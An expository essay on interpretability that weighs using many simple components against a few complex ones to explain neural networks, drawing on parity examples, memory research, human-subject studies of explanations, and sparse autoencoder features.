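# The trade-off between the number and the complexity of components in modular explanations of neural networks

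## What a modular explanation is and why the trade-off arises

A modular explanation of a neural network breaks the network, or one of its outputs, into parts that a person can understand one at a time, and describes how the parts fit together. If the parts are simple, it takes many of them to cover what the network does, and using fewer makes each one harder to understand because it has to cover more.

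### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a program made of a very large number of small arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. It takes numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a numerical code for a piece of text. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by another set of numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero. A unit that computes one such sum and applies the rule to it is a neuron, and the numbers produced along the way are activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A training procedure, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify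 how these models learn but not what they learn.

An explanation can be local or global. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define local interpretability as knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application, and global interpretability as knowing what patterns are present in general. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the insides of networks, mostly pursues global explanations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say its driving question is how a model solved a whole class of problems. The parts of a local explanation are often pieces of the input, such as a patient's fever and cough, while the parts of a global one are usually pieces of the network. Both kinds of explanation raise the problem of how finely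 to divide these pieces.

A component is a part of a modular explanation that the reader should be able to understand without breaking it down further. The wiring is which components feed into which others. Granularity is how finely the explanation divides the network's computation. An explanation is fine-grained if it uses many simple components and coarse-grained if it uses a few complex ones. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes.

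Networks come with some ready-made parts. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, these range from whole layers to attention heads (units that carry information from one position in the text to another) to single neurons. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that compares such parts, notes that heads are easy to go through one by one because a model has far fewer of them than neurons. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the parts of a network that matter for a task, lets the user choose between a coarse setting, which gives each head or block of neurons a single importance score, and a fine setting, which scores every neuron in the block separately and takes more computation.

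A network's ready-made parts, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, are often poor components for an explanation. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem with attention heads, and evidence that whole layers are too coarse. They describe reverse engineering as three steps: decompose the network, describe what each part does, then test the descriptions. The first step sets the granularity, so a poor decomposition causes problems before the description step begins.

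### The trade-off

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) surveyed work in philosophy, cognitive science and the social sciences on how people explain things, and drew five design principles from it in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. Principle D3 is that explanations should be modular and compositional. They objected that most methods produce one large, static explanation, such as a heatmap laid over an image, whereas people explain in several simple statements that build on each other, each covering a little of the evidence.

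In the appendix where they explain the principle, they warn that modularity brings an inherent trade-off between the number of components and their relative complexity. Too many components "might be difficult to understand simultaneously". Simpler components are easier to draw conclusions from, but more of them may be needed. Their method, which scores how strongly each piece of evidence favours one answer over another, includes a penalty for steps that are too small or too large.

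That warning combines two claims. The first is that people struggle with many components at once, which only experiments with readers can settle. The second is that simpler components have to be more numerous. This is a claim about the thing being explained, and for a small enough function one can check it with arithmetic.

### Parity of eight bits

The parity of eight bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The input 10110010 has four ones, so its parity is 0.

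The most direct description is a table that lists every possible input with its output. For an eight-bit input, the table has 2⁸ = 256 rows. It is a single component with no internal wiring and is perfectly faithful to the function, but it is nearly useless unless the reader spots the pattern.

We can instead split the input in half. One table gives the parity of the first four bits and another gives the parity of the last four, with 16 rows each. A third table takes the two results and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, which needs 4 rows. That makes 36 rows in 3 components. For 10110010, the first half (1011) has three ones, so its parity is 1. The second half (0010) has one, so its parity is also 1. The two results match, so the output is 0, as before.

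The third table is the exclusive-or (XOR) gate, and the whole computation can be built from XOR gates alone. Four gates each combine a pair of bits, two more combine the four results, and a last gate combines those two. Seven gates of 4 rows each come to 28 rows. Since all seven gates are the same, it is enough to define the gate once, in 4 rows, and then list seven placements, each specifying the gate's two inputs.

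| Description of 8-bit parity | Components | Rows in total | Rows in the largest component | Connections between components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table | 1 | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Two 4-input tables and one 2-input table | 3 | 36 | 16 | 2 |
| Seven XOR gates, each written out | 7 | 28 | 4 | 6 |
| One XOR gate, defined once and placed seven times | 7 | 4, plus 7 placements | 4 | 6 |

Going from one component to three saves 220 rows. Going from three to seven saves only 8 more, and costs four extra components and four extra connections. After that the big saving comes from reuse, since the seven gates share one definition. (The three-part version can share too: its 4-input tables are identical, so 20 rows would do.)

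Parity is unusually easy to break into small parts. Suppose instead that a coin toss determines each of the 256 outputs. We can still split the table into a 128-row table for inputs that start with 0, another for inputs that start with 1, and an 8-row table that selects one of their outputs based on the first bit. Each of the two large tables is half the size of the original, but the three tables have 264 rows in total, 8 more than the original.

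A cleverer division is unlikely to help, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. There are 2²⁵⁶ different functions from eight bits to one bit. The three-part layout has 36 rows, so it can express at most 2³⁶ of them, and trying every order of the eight input bits multiplies that by only about 40,000. More generally, under any scheme fixed in advance, fewer than one function in a thousand has a description shorter than 246 bits. A coin-toss function therefore almost certainly has no structure that an explanation could use.

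So dividing a function into components helps when the function has structure that the divisions can follow, or when it reuses the same pieces. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that further division is worthwhile as long as it simplifies the components by more than the extra wiring adds to the description.

There is good reason to think that trained networks have a lot of structure, which makes them more like parity than like the coin tosses. They do well on inputs they never met in training, which a table of coin tosses could not do. Sharkey and colleagues call it a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that this ability comes from shared computation, or reuse. Gauderis and colleagues also rely on a theoretical result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into pieces that each depend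 on a small, fixed number of variables, and that the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This result is only somewhat encouraging, because a polynomial number can still be billions and there is no guarantee that a given network computes its function in this way.

### What "number" and "complexity" can mean

Parity can also be computed with a separate detector for each of the 128 inputs, out of 256, that have an odd number of ones. Each detector fires on its own input and no other, and a final component outputs 1 if any detector has fired. This library has 129 components, far more than the seven gates. But on any one input at most one detector fires, while all the gates are active, so the detectors give the simpler explanation if we count only what is active on one input, even though they just restate the lookup table.

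Interpretability methods differ in which of these counts they try to keep low. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's weights into components and train them to be "minimal", meaning that as few as possible should matter for any particular input. The training doesn't limit the total number of components, which can exceed the number of rows or columns in the original weight matrices. Keeping only the per-input count low makes sense for someone tracing a single output, but anyone who wants to understand the entire network eventually has to study all the components.

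A third count is the number of components shown to the reader, which can be smaller than the number in the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend giving only the most relevant facts, and suggest that when there are many pieces of evidence, a display should show only those above some threshold.

Connections should be counted separately from components because their number can grow much faster. Seven components can form 21 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Parity needs only six connections between its seven gates, which is a large part of why the gate version is easy to understand. If every gate fed every later one, knowing what each gate does would not help much. Gauderis and colleagues warn that once the diagram gets too big, an interpreter can no longer reconstruct the interactions.

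"Complexity" is just as vague. The obvious measure for a table is its number of rows. The measure for a piece of a network might be the number of parameters, the number of dimensions in the activations, or the rank of a matrix, which is roughly how many independent patterns the matrix responds to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, separate three senses in which an explanation can be simple: it posits few entities, it takes few bits to write down, or a short program can generate it. They are wary of counting entities, because a very complicated object and a very simple one each count as one. By that measure, the best explanation of parity is the 256-row table, because the whole table counts as one entity.

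The description also depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who can count can replace all the tables with one sentence: count the ones and check whether the total is odd. This is a single, simple component only because the reader already knows how to count. Psychologists call a group of items that a person handles as one unit a cognitive chunk, and an engineer familiar with the XOR gate handles it as one chunk rather than four rows. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open whether people can handle similar numbers of different kinds of chunk, given that a prototype (a typical example standing for a whole category) can contain far more information than a single feature.

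### The frontier, and the price in faithfulness

However, cutting the number of components does not always make them more complex. The 128 detectors are worse than the seven gates in both number and complexity, since there are about eighteen times as many of them and each takes eight bits to specify, while a gate takes four.

The trade-off holds only among decompositions on the frontier, where no equally faithful alternative improves on the number or the complexity of components without doing worse on the other. If complexity is measured by total rows, the division into 36 rows falls slightly short of this frontier. Three components can do the same job with 32 rows: one table takes the first three bits (8 rows), another takes the next three (8 rows), and a third takes their two results and the last two bits (16 rows). The largest table has 16 rows in both divisions.

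Nobody knows where the frontier lies for a real network. Neurons may well not be on it, since there are many of them and each can respond to several unrelated things. If a new method finds fewer and simpler components than an old one, this shows that the old decomposition was not on the frontier, and it doesn't refute the trade-off.

The easy way to make an explanation shorter is to give up some faithfulness. "The output is always 0" describes eight-bit parity with one component and one row, but it is right on only 128 of the 256 inputs, which is no better than guessing. For the function that outputs 1 only when all eight bits are 1, the same explanation is right on 255 of the 256 inputs, and wrong on the only input where the function outputs 1. An explanation can therefore have a high average score and still be wrong on the case a reader cares about.

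Gauderis and colleagues deal with this by having the user set a minimum level of faithfulness, then looking for the least complex explanation that meets it. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues are stricter in their fifth principle, under which the explainer should leave out less relevant facts if the explanation becomes easier to understand and stays equally faithful. Either way, comparing two methods by their component counts makes little sense without knowing how faithful each is, and on which inputs.

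Matching the network's outputs may not be enough either. Gauderis and colleagues call this match behavioural faithfulness, and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps inside the explanation also match the steps inside the network. Seven XOR gates can form a tree, as above, or a chain that takes in one bit at a time and keeps a running parity. Both have seven components, 28 rows and six internal connections, and they agree on all 256 inputs. A network that computes parity might work like the tree, like the chain, or by adding up the ones. Someone who had checked only the outputs could not tell which. To test an explanation further, they could change one of the network's internal signals and see whether the result is what the explanation predicts.

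## How readers cope with many components and with complex ones

People can keep only a few separate items in mind at once, and they can work out the interactions among only a few variables at once. Dividing a modular explanation more finely therefore leaves readers fewer interacting variables to work out within each component, but more components to keep in mind.

### How many items people can hold

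In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, the psychologist George Miller (1956) concluded that short-term memory holds a roughly constant number of chunks, such as digits or words, almost regardless of how much information each contains. People can repeat about seven random decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so if memory had a fixed capacity in bits, people could repeat only two or three such words. In an experiment by J. R. M. Hayes, they managed about five. They also managed about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each. The information they held was therefore more than five times greater for words than for binary digits, at 50 bits compared with 9, while the number of items fell only from nine to five.

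Taken at face value, this would favour coarse explanations with about seven components, each as rich as possible. But in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan put the real limit at three to five chunks and called Miller's seven a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Complicated items also seem to take up more room in memory than simple ones. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* collects results in which people remembered around eight digits, close to six concrete words, four or five colours, and only one or two shaded cubes.

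*Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes experiments in which people recalled less as lists got longer, even when the number of chunks stayed the same, perhaps because some chunks broke back down into their parts. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, four familiar word pairs were about as hard to recall as eight single words when people had to recall them in strict order, but six familiar pairs were about as hard as six single words when order didn't count. When people couldn't silently rehearse, they recalled about three chunks, regardless of the chunks' size.

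The most relevant result for explanations that include connections between components may come from Oberauer's (2019) *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*. He gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on a randomly chosen word. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly answered with another word from the same list and very rarely with a word that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where. If this carries over to explanations, someone who has read about thirty components would recognise each one but confuse which feeds into which.

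All these people were working from memory, seconds after seeing or hearing the items. A reader with a diagram can look back at it, so four chunks is closer to a limit on how much the reader can use between glances than a limit on the size of an explanation. Exceeding that limit should slow readers down before it makes them fail.

### How many variables people can relate

Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure in younger patients and raises it in older ones. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the drug's effect depends on age. If the reversal happens only in women, there is a three-way interaction between drug, age and sex, and describing the drug's effect requires both the patient's age and sex.

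Graeme Halford and his team used such interactions to measure how many variables a person can handle, because people can't understand an interaction by breaking it into smaller subtasks. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports that people interpreting graphs of interactions were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. A news release from the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, adds that people's confidence also fell, and warns that an overloaded worker may simplify the task by leaving out some factors. A reader of an explanation could also leave out factors without noticing.

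The parity function from the previous section is an eight-way interaction, because the effect of switching on one bit depends on all seven others. An XOR gate relates only two inputs. The 16-row tables in the three-component version relate four, the level at which Halford's participants started to struggle. A reader who doesn't know the trick of counting ones should therefore find the seven gates easier to follow than the three tables, even though there are more of them.

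Educational psychologists reached a similar view by studying how students learn. Cognitive load theory, which John Sweller developed, measures a task's complexity by its element interactivity. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) defines an element as anything a person needs to process and learn. Interacting elements make sense only when the learner processes them together, and the number the learner must process at once determines the load. On this account, a hundred unrelated facts take a long time to learn, but none of them is hard. A hundred components would likewise be manageable if the reader could study each alone, while ten could be too many if each depended on the other nine.

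Chen and colleagues add that element interactivity depends on what the reader already knows as well as the structure of the material. This is consistent with the engineer treating an XOR gate as one chunk.

### What chunking gains and what it costs

Miller describes a demonstration by Sidney Smith that illustrates the trade-off between number and complexity. A string of 18 binary digits is far longer than people can repeat after one hearing. Grouping the digits in pairs and renaming each pair with a single digit (00 becomes 0, 01 becomes 1, 10 becomes 2, and 11 becomes 3) leaves only nine digits to remember. Bigger groups leave even fewer digits but require a bigger code.

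| Size of group | Items to remember, for 18 binary digits | Names in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 (one incomplete) | 16 |
| 5 | 4 (one incomplete) | 32 |

Grouping the digits in pairs instead of singly removes nine items and adds two names, while grouping them in fives instead of fours removes one item and adds sixteen names.

Smith first measured the memory spans of 20 people, who averaged nine binary digits and seven octal digits (the digits 0 to 7). He then taught each coding scheme to five of them, for five or ten minutes. Everyone's span for binary digits increased, but by less than expected, especially with larger groups of digits. Miller's explanation is that people miss the next group while translating the last one unless the translation is almost automatic. Smith then practiced until he was fluent. He could remember 12 octal digits,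 and with groups of two and three he remembered 24 and 36 binary digits, or 12 chunks each time. With groups of four and five he remembered about 40 binary digits, or about 10 and 8 chunks.

Chunking therefore reduces the load on memory but relies on knowledge the reader must already have. It also hides detail. A person who has stored "5" for 101 can't say what the middle digit was without translating back, and a reader who remembers a component by a short name must likewise recall what the name stands for to answer a question about what happens inside it.

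### Rules about aliens

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested number and complexity directly, using explanations made of written rules. The rules were about aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. A supposed machine learning system had worked out what each alien likes to eat in different settings (the recipe version) or which drugs suit its symptoms (the clinical version). The explanation was a decision set, a list of lines that each give a condition and the kinds of food or drug that follow from it.

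Participants did three tasks with each kind of explanation. In simulation, they chose a recommendation that would satisfy the alien. In verification, they checked whether a given recommendation would satisfy it. In the counterfactual task, they judged whether the answer would change if one observation about the alien were different. Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy first and speed second, and recorded time, accuracy and a rating of how hard the explanation was to use.

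The team recruited 150 people for each of six experiments, three in each domain, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept only those who got every question right in one of two practice sets, and dropped six who took more than five minutes over a single question. That left 367 people, between 52 and 70 per experiment, so the results describe only the two fifths of recruits who were able and willing to follow the rules.

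One pair of experiments varied size, with lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines that each ended in 2 or 5 output terms. Another pair varied how often input conditions recurred, from two to five times. The remaining pair is the most relevant to components because it varied the number of cognitive chunks (1, 3 or 5), which Lage and colleagues define as combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Half of these explanations defined each chunk on its own line and then referred to it by name, while the other half wrote out the full combination each time.

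Much the same team had run an earlier study with verification only, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). It recruited 600 people and kept between 70 and 88 per experiment. In its example of a named chunk, one line defined "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and later lines just said "windy". The table gives the change in response time, in seconds, from the regressions in both studies, which include only correct answers.

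| Change to the explanation | Lage and colleagues, clinical | Lage and colleagues, recipe | Narayanan and colleagues, clinical | Narayanan and colleagues, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| One more output term per line | +2.4 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +1.3 |
| One more chunk | +6.0 | +5.9 | +4.6 | +8.4 |
| Chunks left unnamed | −13.0 | −7.9 | −11.8 | −15.3 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 | +0.9 | +2.1 | +2.4 |

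In the 2019 study, each extra chunk took people about six seconds longer, several times the increase for an extra line. People were faster with fewer, more complex lines that left the chunks unnamed than with more numerous, simpler lines that named them, by about 13 seconds in one domain and 8 in the other. Both teams had expected naming a chunk to save time.

Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions made the explanation harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might cancel the effect. Someone reading the unnamed version could answer the question from one long line, instead of finding a definition and then the line that uses it. Narayanan and colleagues also point out that every definition adds a line, though they thought the effect was larger than the extra lines would explain. The table allows a rough check. The explanations had three chunks on average, so naming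 them added three lines. At the 2019 rates, those lines account for 3 to 3.5 seconds, between a quarter and two fifths of the difference. At the 2018 rates, they account for 10 to 11 seconds, most of the difference. Both shares are probably too low, because readers could skip an irrelevant line but had to use every definition.

The design also gave names little chance to help. A named chunk appeared only twice after its definition, and every question concerned a new alien, so nobody got to know a chunk well enough to stop looking it up. These weren't yet chunks in Miller's sense, and were more like Smith's codes after five minutes of study, without the later drilling. Lage and colleagues mention work by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised did sometimes speed up simulation. The experiment shows that splitting off a component slows the reader down when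 the component is unfamiliar and rarely reused, but it doesn't show that coarse explanations are better in general.

In the 2019 study, no change to the explanation clearly affected accuracy, probably because careful participants took longer instead of making mistakes. In the 2018 study, people in the clinical domain made more errors when explanations were longer and, oddly, fewer when they contained more chunks. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether new concepts force people to concentrate.

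The task mattered about as much as the explanation. Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation, depending on the experiment, and people got more of them wrong. Researchers who change a signal inside a network and predict the result are also answering a counterfactual question, so judging an explanation by how easy it makes simulation may overstate how well it supports that work.

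The 2019 paper is inconsistent about the effect of length. Lage and colleagues write that the number of lines and output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe domain, but their table has the small p-values in the clinical column. For lines, the p-value is 0.000014 in the clinical column and 0.003 in the recipe column. They corrected for multiple comparisons across 66 tests, which puts the threshold at about 0.0008, and only the clinical p-values meet it. The text and tables are reversed in the same way for counterfactual questions, verification questions, and satisfaction with unnamed chunks. Most likely the domain labels are swapped in either the tables or the text. This doesn't change the sizes of the effects, but the paper can't reliably support an argument that depends on which domain they belong to.

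### Eight coefficients and fifty kinks

Each alien chunk was a small logical puzzle, so adding chunks increased both the number of components and the amount of reasoning. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) varied the number of components while keeping each one as simple as possible. They showed people a model that predicts New York apartment prices by multiplying each feature by a fixed coefficient, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and adding up the results, with no interactions between features.

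In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The researchers matched the models so that they made the same predictions for the apartments the researchers compared, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. Participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it.

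With two visible coefficients, their guesses were off by $132,000 on average, and with eight they were off by $261,000. When the coefficients were hidden, the average errors were $206,000 for two features and $239,000 for eight. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to match the rest of the United States, gave the same ordering. So even when the components are trivial and readers can take them one at a time, eight can be too many to use, and showing them can be worse than hiding them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, but unwillingness to do eight multiplications would produce the same results.

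Being able to simulate a model better didn't help people much in other ways. It didn't lead them to follow the model's predictions more closely when doing so would have improved their own estimates. The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model badly overpriced it. In two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. The effect didn't appear in a third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimate before seeing the model's, and it disappeared in a fourth when people saw a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Showing the coefficients may have drawn attention away from the apartment itself.

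The opposite case is to keep the number at one and make that component more complex. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, did this with generalized additive models (GAMs), which draw a curve for each input feature and add up the values read off the curves. They had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading 144 such curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning the peaks and troughs in the curve:

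effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of kinks)

The formula explains 86.4% of the variation in the curves' average ratings, compared with 73.2% for the number of kinks without the logarithm. Because of the logarithm, each extra kink adds less predicted effort than the one before. Going from one kink to two raises the predicted effort by 0.56, and going from eleven to twelve raises it by 0.11. The formula predicts an effort of 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50.

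The formula is good evidence about how hard a single curve looks, and a preliminary analysis suggests that more people misread values from the curves it rates as harder. It does not show that putting the complexity in a few curves makes an explanation easier to read. The predicted effort is 5.3 for one curve with twelve kinks and about 3.6 for each of four curves with three kinks, or 14.5 in total, but nobody has shown that such ratings add up. A scale that stops at 9 may also be enough to make the predicted effort level off as kinks are added. People rated the curves without any context, and Kruschel and colleagues say that they did not measure the load of interpreting several features at the same time. All their participants had a perfect score on a graph-reading test. COGAM, an earlier method that limits the load of such curves, counts the segments between trend reversals instead, which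 predicts the ratings almost equally well.

### What people like and what they can use

Lage and colleagues cite Tania Lombrozo (2007) as showing that people prefer explanations that are both simple and probable. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, describe a bias towards judging an explanation more probable when it has fewer clauses. But a shorter explanation of a network may be less faithful, and readers who take simplicity as a sign of truth won't notice.

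But people sometimes prefer longer explanations, which aren't always good for them. Bo and colleagues also report that oversimplified explanations erode trust. Lage and colleagues mention studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret than smaller ones. They also mention a study of clinical decision support by Adrian Bussone and others, in which very detailed explanations raised trust and made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations avoided the overreliance but lowered trust.

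Asking readers what they think of an explanation is a poor substitute for testing how well they can use it. In the alien experiments, people mostly gave worse ratings to the explanations that slowed them down. Lage and colleagues warn that these ratings may reflect how Mechanical Turk pays, since finishing faster means a higher hourly rate, more than what people find clear. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients said they were more confident in its predictions than people who saw the eight-feature model without them, but they didn't follow it any more closely. The difference in confidence was only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and it didn't reappear in the second experiment.

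Bo and colleagues suggest presenting a simple base explanation and then only the exceptions to it, which gives readers more detail without overloading them. In their example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of an ordinary house, and a further $51,000 if the house is larger. With four features, separate explanations for the two groups of houses would need eight numbers. If only the bathroom figure differs, the base plus one exception needs five. This is the same saving that reuse gave for the XOR gates, and it depends on the two groups sharing most of their numbers.

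### People reading features

None of these experiments used components from inside a large neural network, but in 2025 and 2026 several teams showed people such components, mostly features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites the activations of a larger one as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. To interpret a feature, a reader looks at the inputs that activate it most strongly and tries to describe what they have in common.

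The simplest test is to ask people whether a feature makes sense. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 people looked at visualizations of SAE features and single neurons in image models, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. This measures only their impressions, and someone who feels sure of the common theme in five pictures can be wrong about it.

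*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which started with 21 participants. They looked at five images with a feature's activation marked on each part, and had to name the concept. They then had to predict the activations in 16 patches of each of ten new images, half of which strongly activate the feature. This tests whether people can use what they think they have understood, as the simulation task did for the aliens. But it covered only two features, leafless branches and bodies of water, both chosen from among those with the highest activations.

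*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that helps readers cope with many features by letting them skip most of them. Each row of a table shows how often one feature is active and how often the model is wrong when that feature is active. Users can rank and filter the rows to find features worth a closer look. Five PhD students who already knew about SAEs tried the tool in a usability pilot. Filtering saves the reader work only if the ranking brings up the right features, and five experts exploring freely can't establish that.

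In the rating and prediction tests, people dealt with one feature at a time. At best, these tests show whether a single component is simple enough to understand. They don't show how many components a person can combine to understand the network, and the experiments on memory and on apartment prices suggest that the number of components will cause trouble before their complexity does.

### Language models as readers

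A large dictionary has too many features for people to describe by hand. At one minute per feature, a million features would take one person about eight years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use language models instead. One model, the explainer, receives text that activates a feature and writes a short description. Another, the judge, is given the description and some new passages, and predicts which passages will activate the feature. The more often it is right, the higher the feature's automated interpretability score.

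For *C2R* (2026), which presents a way of training SAEs, three people did the same job as the models on 30 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, making 450 predictions each. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, matched 97.3% of the human predictions. The scores from people and the model agreed less closely. Their correlation was 0.74, which means a little over half the variation in one goes with variation in the other. That is good enough for comparing two SAEs over many features, but less good for deciding whether to believe the description of a particular feature.

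*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that interprets a feature using both the inputs that activate it and its effect on the output. Two researchers independently rated the agent's interpretations of 40 features. One agreed with the agent about whether the interpretation was good enough in 38 cases, and the other in 37. The researchers agreed with each other in 37 cases, so they disagreed with the agent about as often as they disagreed with each other. However, they rated how plausible the interpretations were, which doesn't show that the interpretations are correct.

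A feature can have this problem and still get a high score. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests a feature by having a language model write new passages that should activate it. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those passages that do. Eight of the features studied had an automated interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. For three of them, the zero may be an artefact, because the new passages opened with the words that were supposed to trigger the feature. For the other five, the description fits the text that activates the feature, but a reader can't use it to predict when the feature will be active. If such a feature were described as "mentions of poison", a reader who saw that it was inactive would conclude that the network isn't representing poison, and could easily be wrong.

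Automated scores can also underrate features. Features with high sensitivity and low automated scores mostly looked interpretable when people inspected them, so discarding features below some score will lose some good components.

Automation removes the limit on how many components people can describe, because each description is a separate job and a thousand copies of a model can work in parallel. It doesn't change how many components a person can hold in mind or relate to each other. Reading a million descriptions at five seconds each would take 35 working weeks, and the reader would forget nearly all of them by the end.

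A language model could also read the descriptions, pick out the few that bear on a question, and summarise them. The person would then have few enough components to handle, but would be relying on a selection they didn't make. Checking that selection means testing what the model left out as well as what it kept. For instance, the person could switch off the chosen components to see if the network's behaviour changes as expected from the summary, then switch off some of the rejected ones to see if it stays the same. The individual descriptions also need spot checks to see whether the text that activates a feature fits its description, and whether new text that fits the description activates the feature. If 5% of a million descriptions were wrong, there would be 50,000 mistakes, and a sample of 40 would contain about two.

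## Explaining one prediction with groups and steps

The experiments with readers suggest that an explanation should show a person few parts at once and keep each part easy to work out. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, who stated the trade-off in their principle D3, built a method that lets the explainer adjust both the number of parts shown at once and the difficulty of each. It explains single predictions by classifiers, models that choose one answer from a fixed list of classes. The method can merge input features into groups and compare the classes over several steps instead of all at once.

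### Weight of evidence

Both adjustments rely on weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950 onwards. It compares how likely a piece of evidence e is under one hypothesis h with how likely it is under an alternative h′:

woe(h/h′ : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, the fever's weight of evidence for flu is log 2, or about 0.7 with natural logarithms. A positive weight favours h, a negative one favours h′, and zero favours neither. By Bayes' rule, the weight of evidence is also exactly what the evidence adds to the log odds:

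log odds after the evidence = log odds before the evidence + weight of evidence

Weights add up over parts of the input because probabilities multiply. Suppose a fever is four times as likely with flu as with a cold and, among people with a fever, chills are 1.5 times as likely with flu. The two symptoms together are then six times as likely with flu. Taking logarithms turns 4 × 1.5 = 6 into 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8.

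The order of the symptoms changes their shares but not the total. If chills on their own are three times as likely with flu, then a fever among people with chills must be twice as likely with flu, since the two factors must still multiply to 6. The share for chills is then 1.1, and the share for fever is 0.7, half of what it was when fever came first.

Merging the two symptoms into one group removes this ambiguity, because the group gets 1.8 in either order. In general, the explainer can divide the features into m groups S₁ to Sₘ in any way, and the same sum holds with each group in place of a single feature:

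woe(h/h′ : x) = Σᵢ log [ P(x in Sᵢ | x in S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁, h) / P(x in Sᵢ | x in S₁, …, Sᵢ₋₁, h′) ]

Putting each feature in its own group gives the finest explanation, and putting all the features in one group gives a single number. The total is the same however the features are grouped. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues, 2019) merges 30 measurements of breast tissue into 10 groups, each containing the average, standard error and worst value of one property. For images of handwritten digits, it uses squares of 7 by 7 pixels, which reduces 784 pixels to 16 parts. A later tool, *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), uses visual concepts as the parts and shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses.

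However, an explanation with fewer parts hides more information. If one feature in a group has a weight of 3 and another has −3, the group's weight is zero, the same as that of a group that has nothing to do with the prediction. Leaving out small weights can also mislead. Good's rule of thumb is to show only weights above 2 or below −2, but ten groups with a weight of 0.5 each add up to 5, which is decisive evidence on the scale that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues use.

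The method also requires the likelihood of each input under each class. Most classifiers don't compute this, so the explainer has to fit a second model to the classifier's predictions. One option that takes little compute is naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class. In the flu example it would multiply 4 by 3 and get 12 instead of 6, because it counts the overlap between fever and chills twice. Grouping the symptoms doesn't correct this. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that they could estimate the weights well from limited data, but they tested this on a classifier that made the same independence assumption, and they note that they didn't measure the error from that assumption.

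### Ruling out classes step by step

Comparing the predicted class with all the others at once isn't very informative when there are many of them. The algorithm therefore starts with the full list of classes and narrows it in steps. At each step, it selects a smaller set U from the remaining classes, U_prev, keeping the predicted class in U and ruling out the rest. It shows the prior log odds of U against the classes it has just ruled out, and the weight of evidence from each feature or group. It stops when only the predicted class is left.

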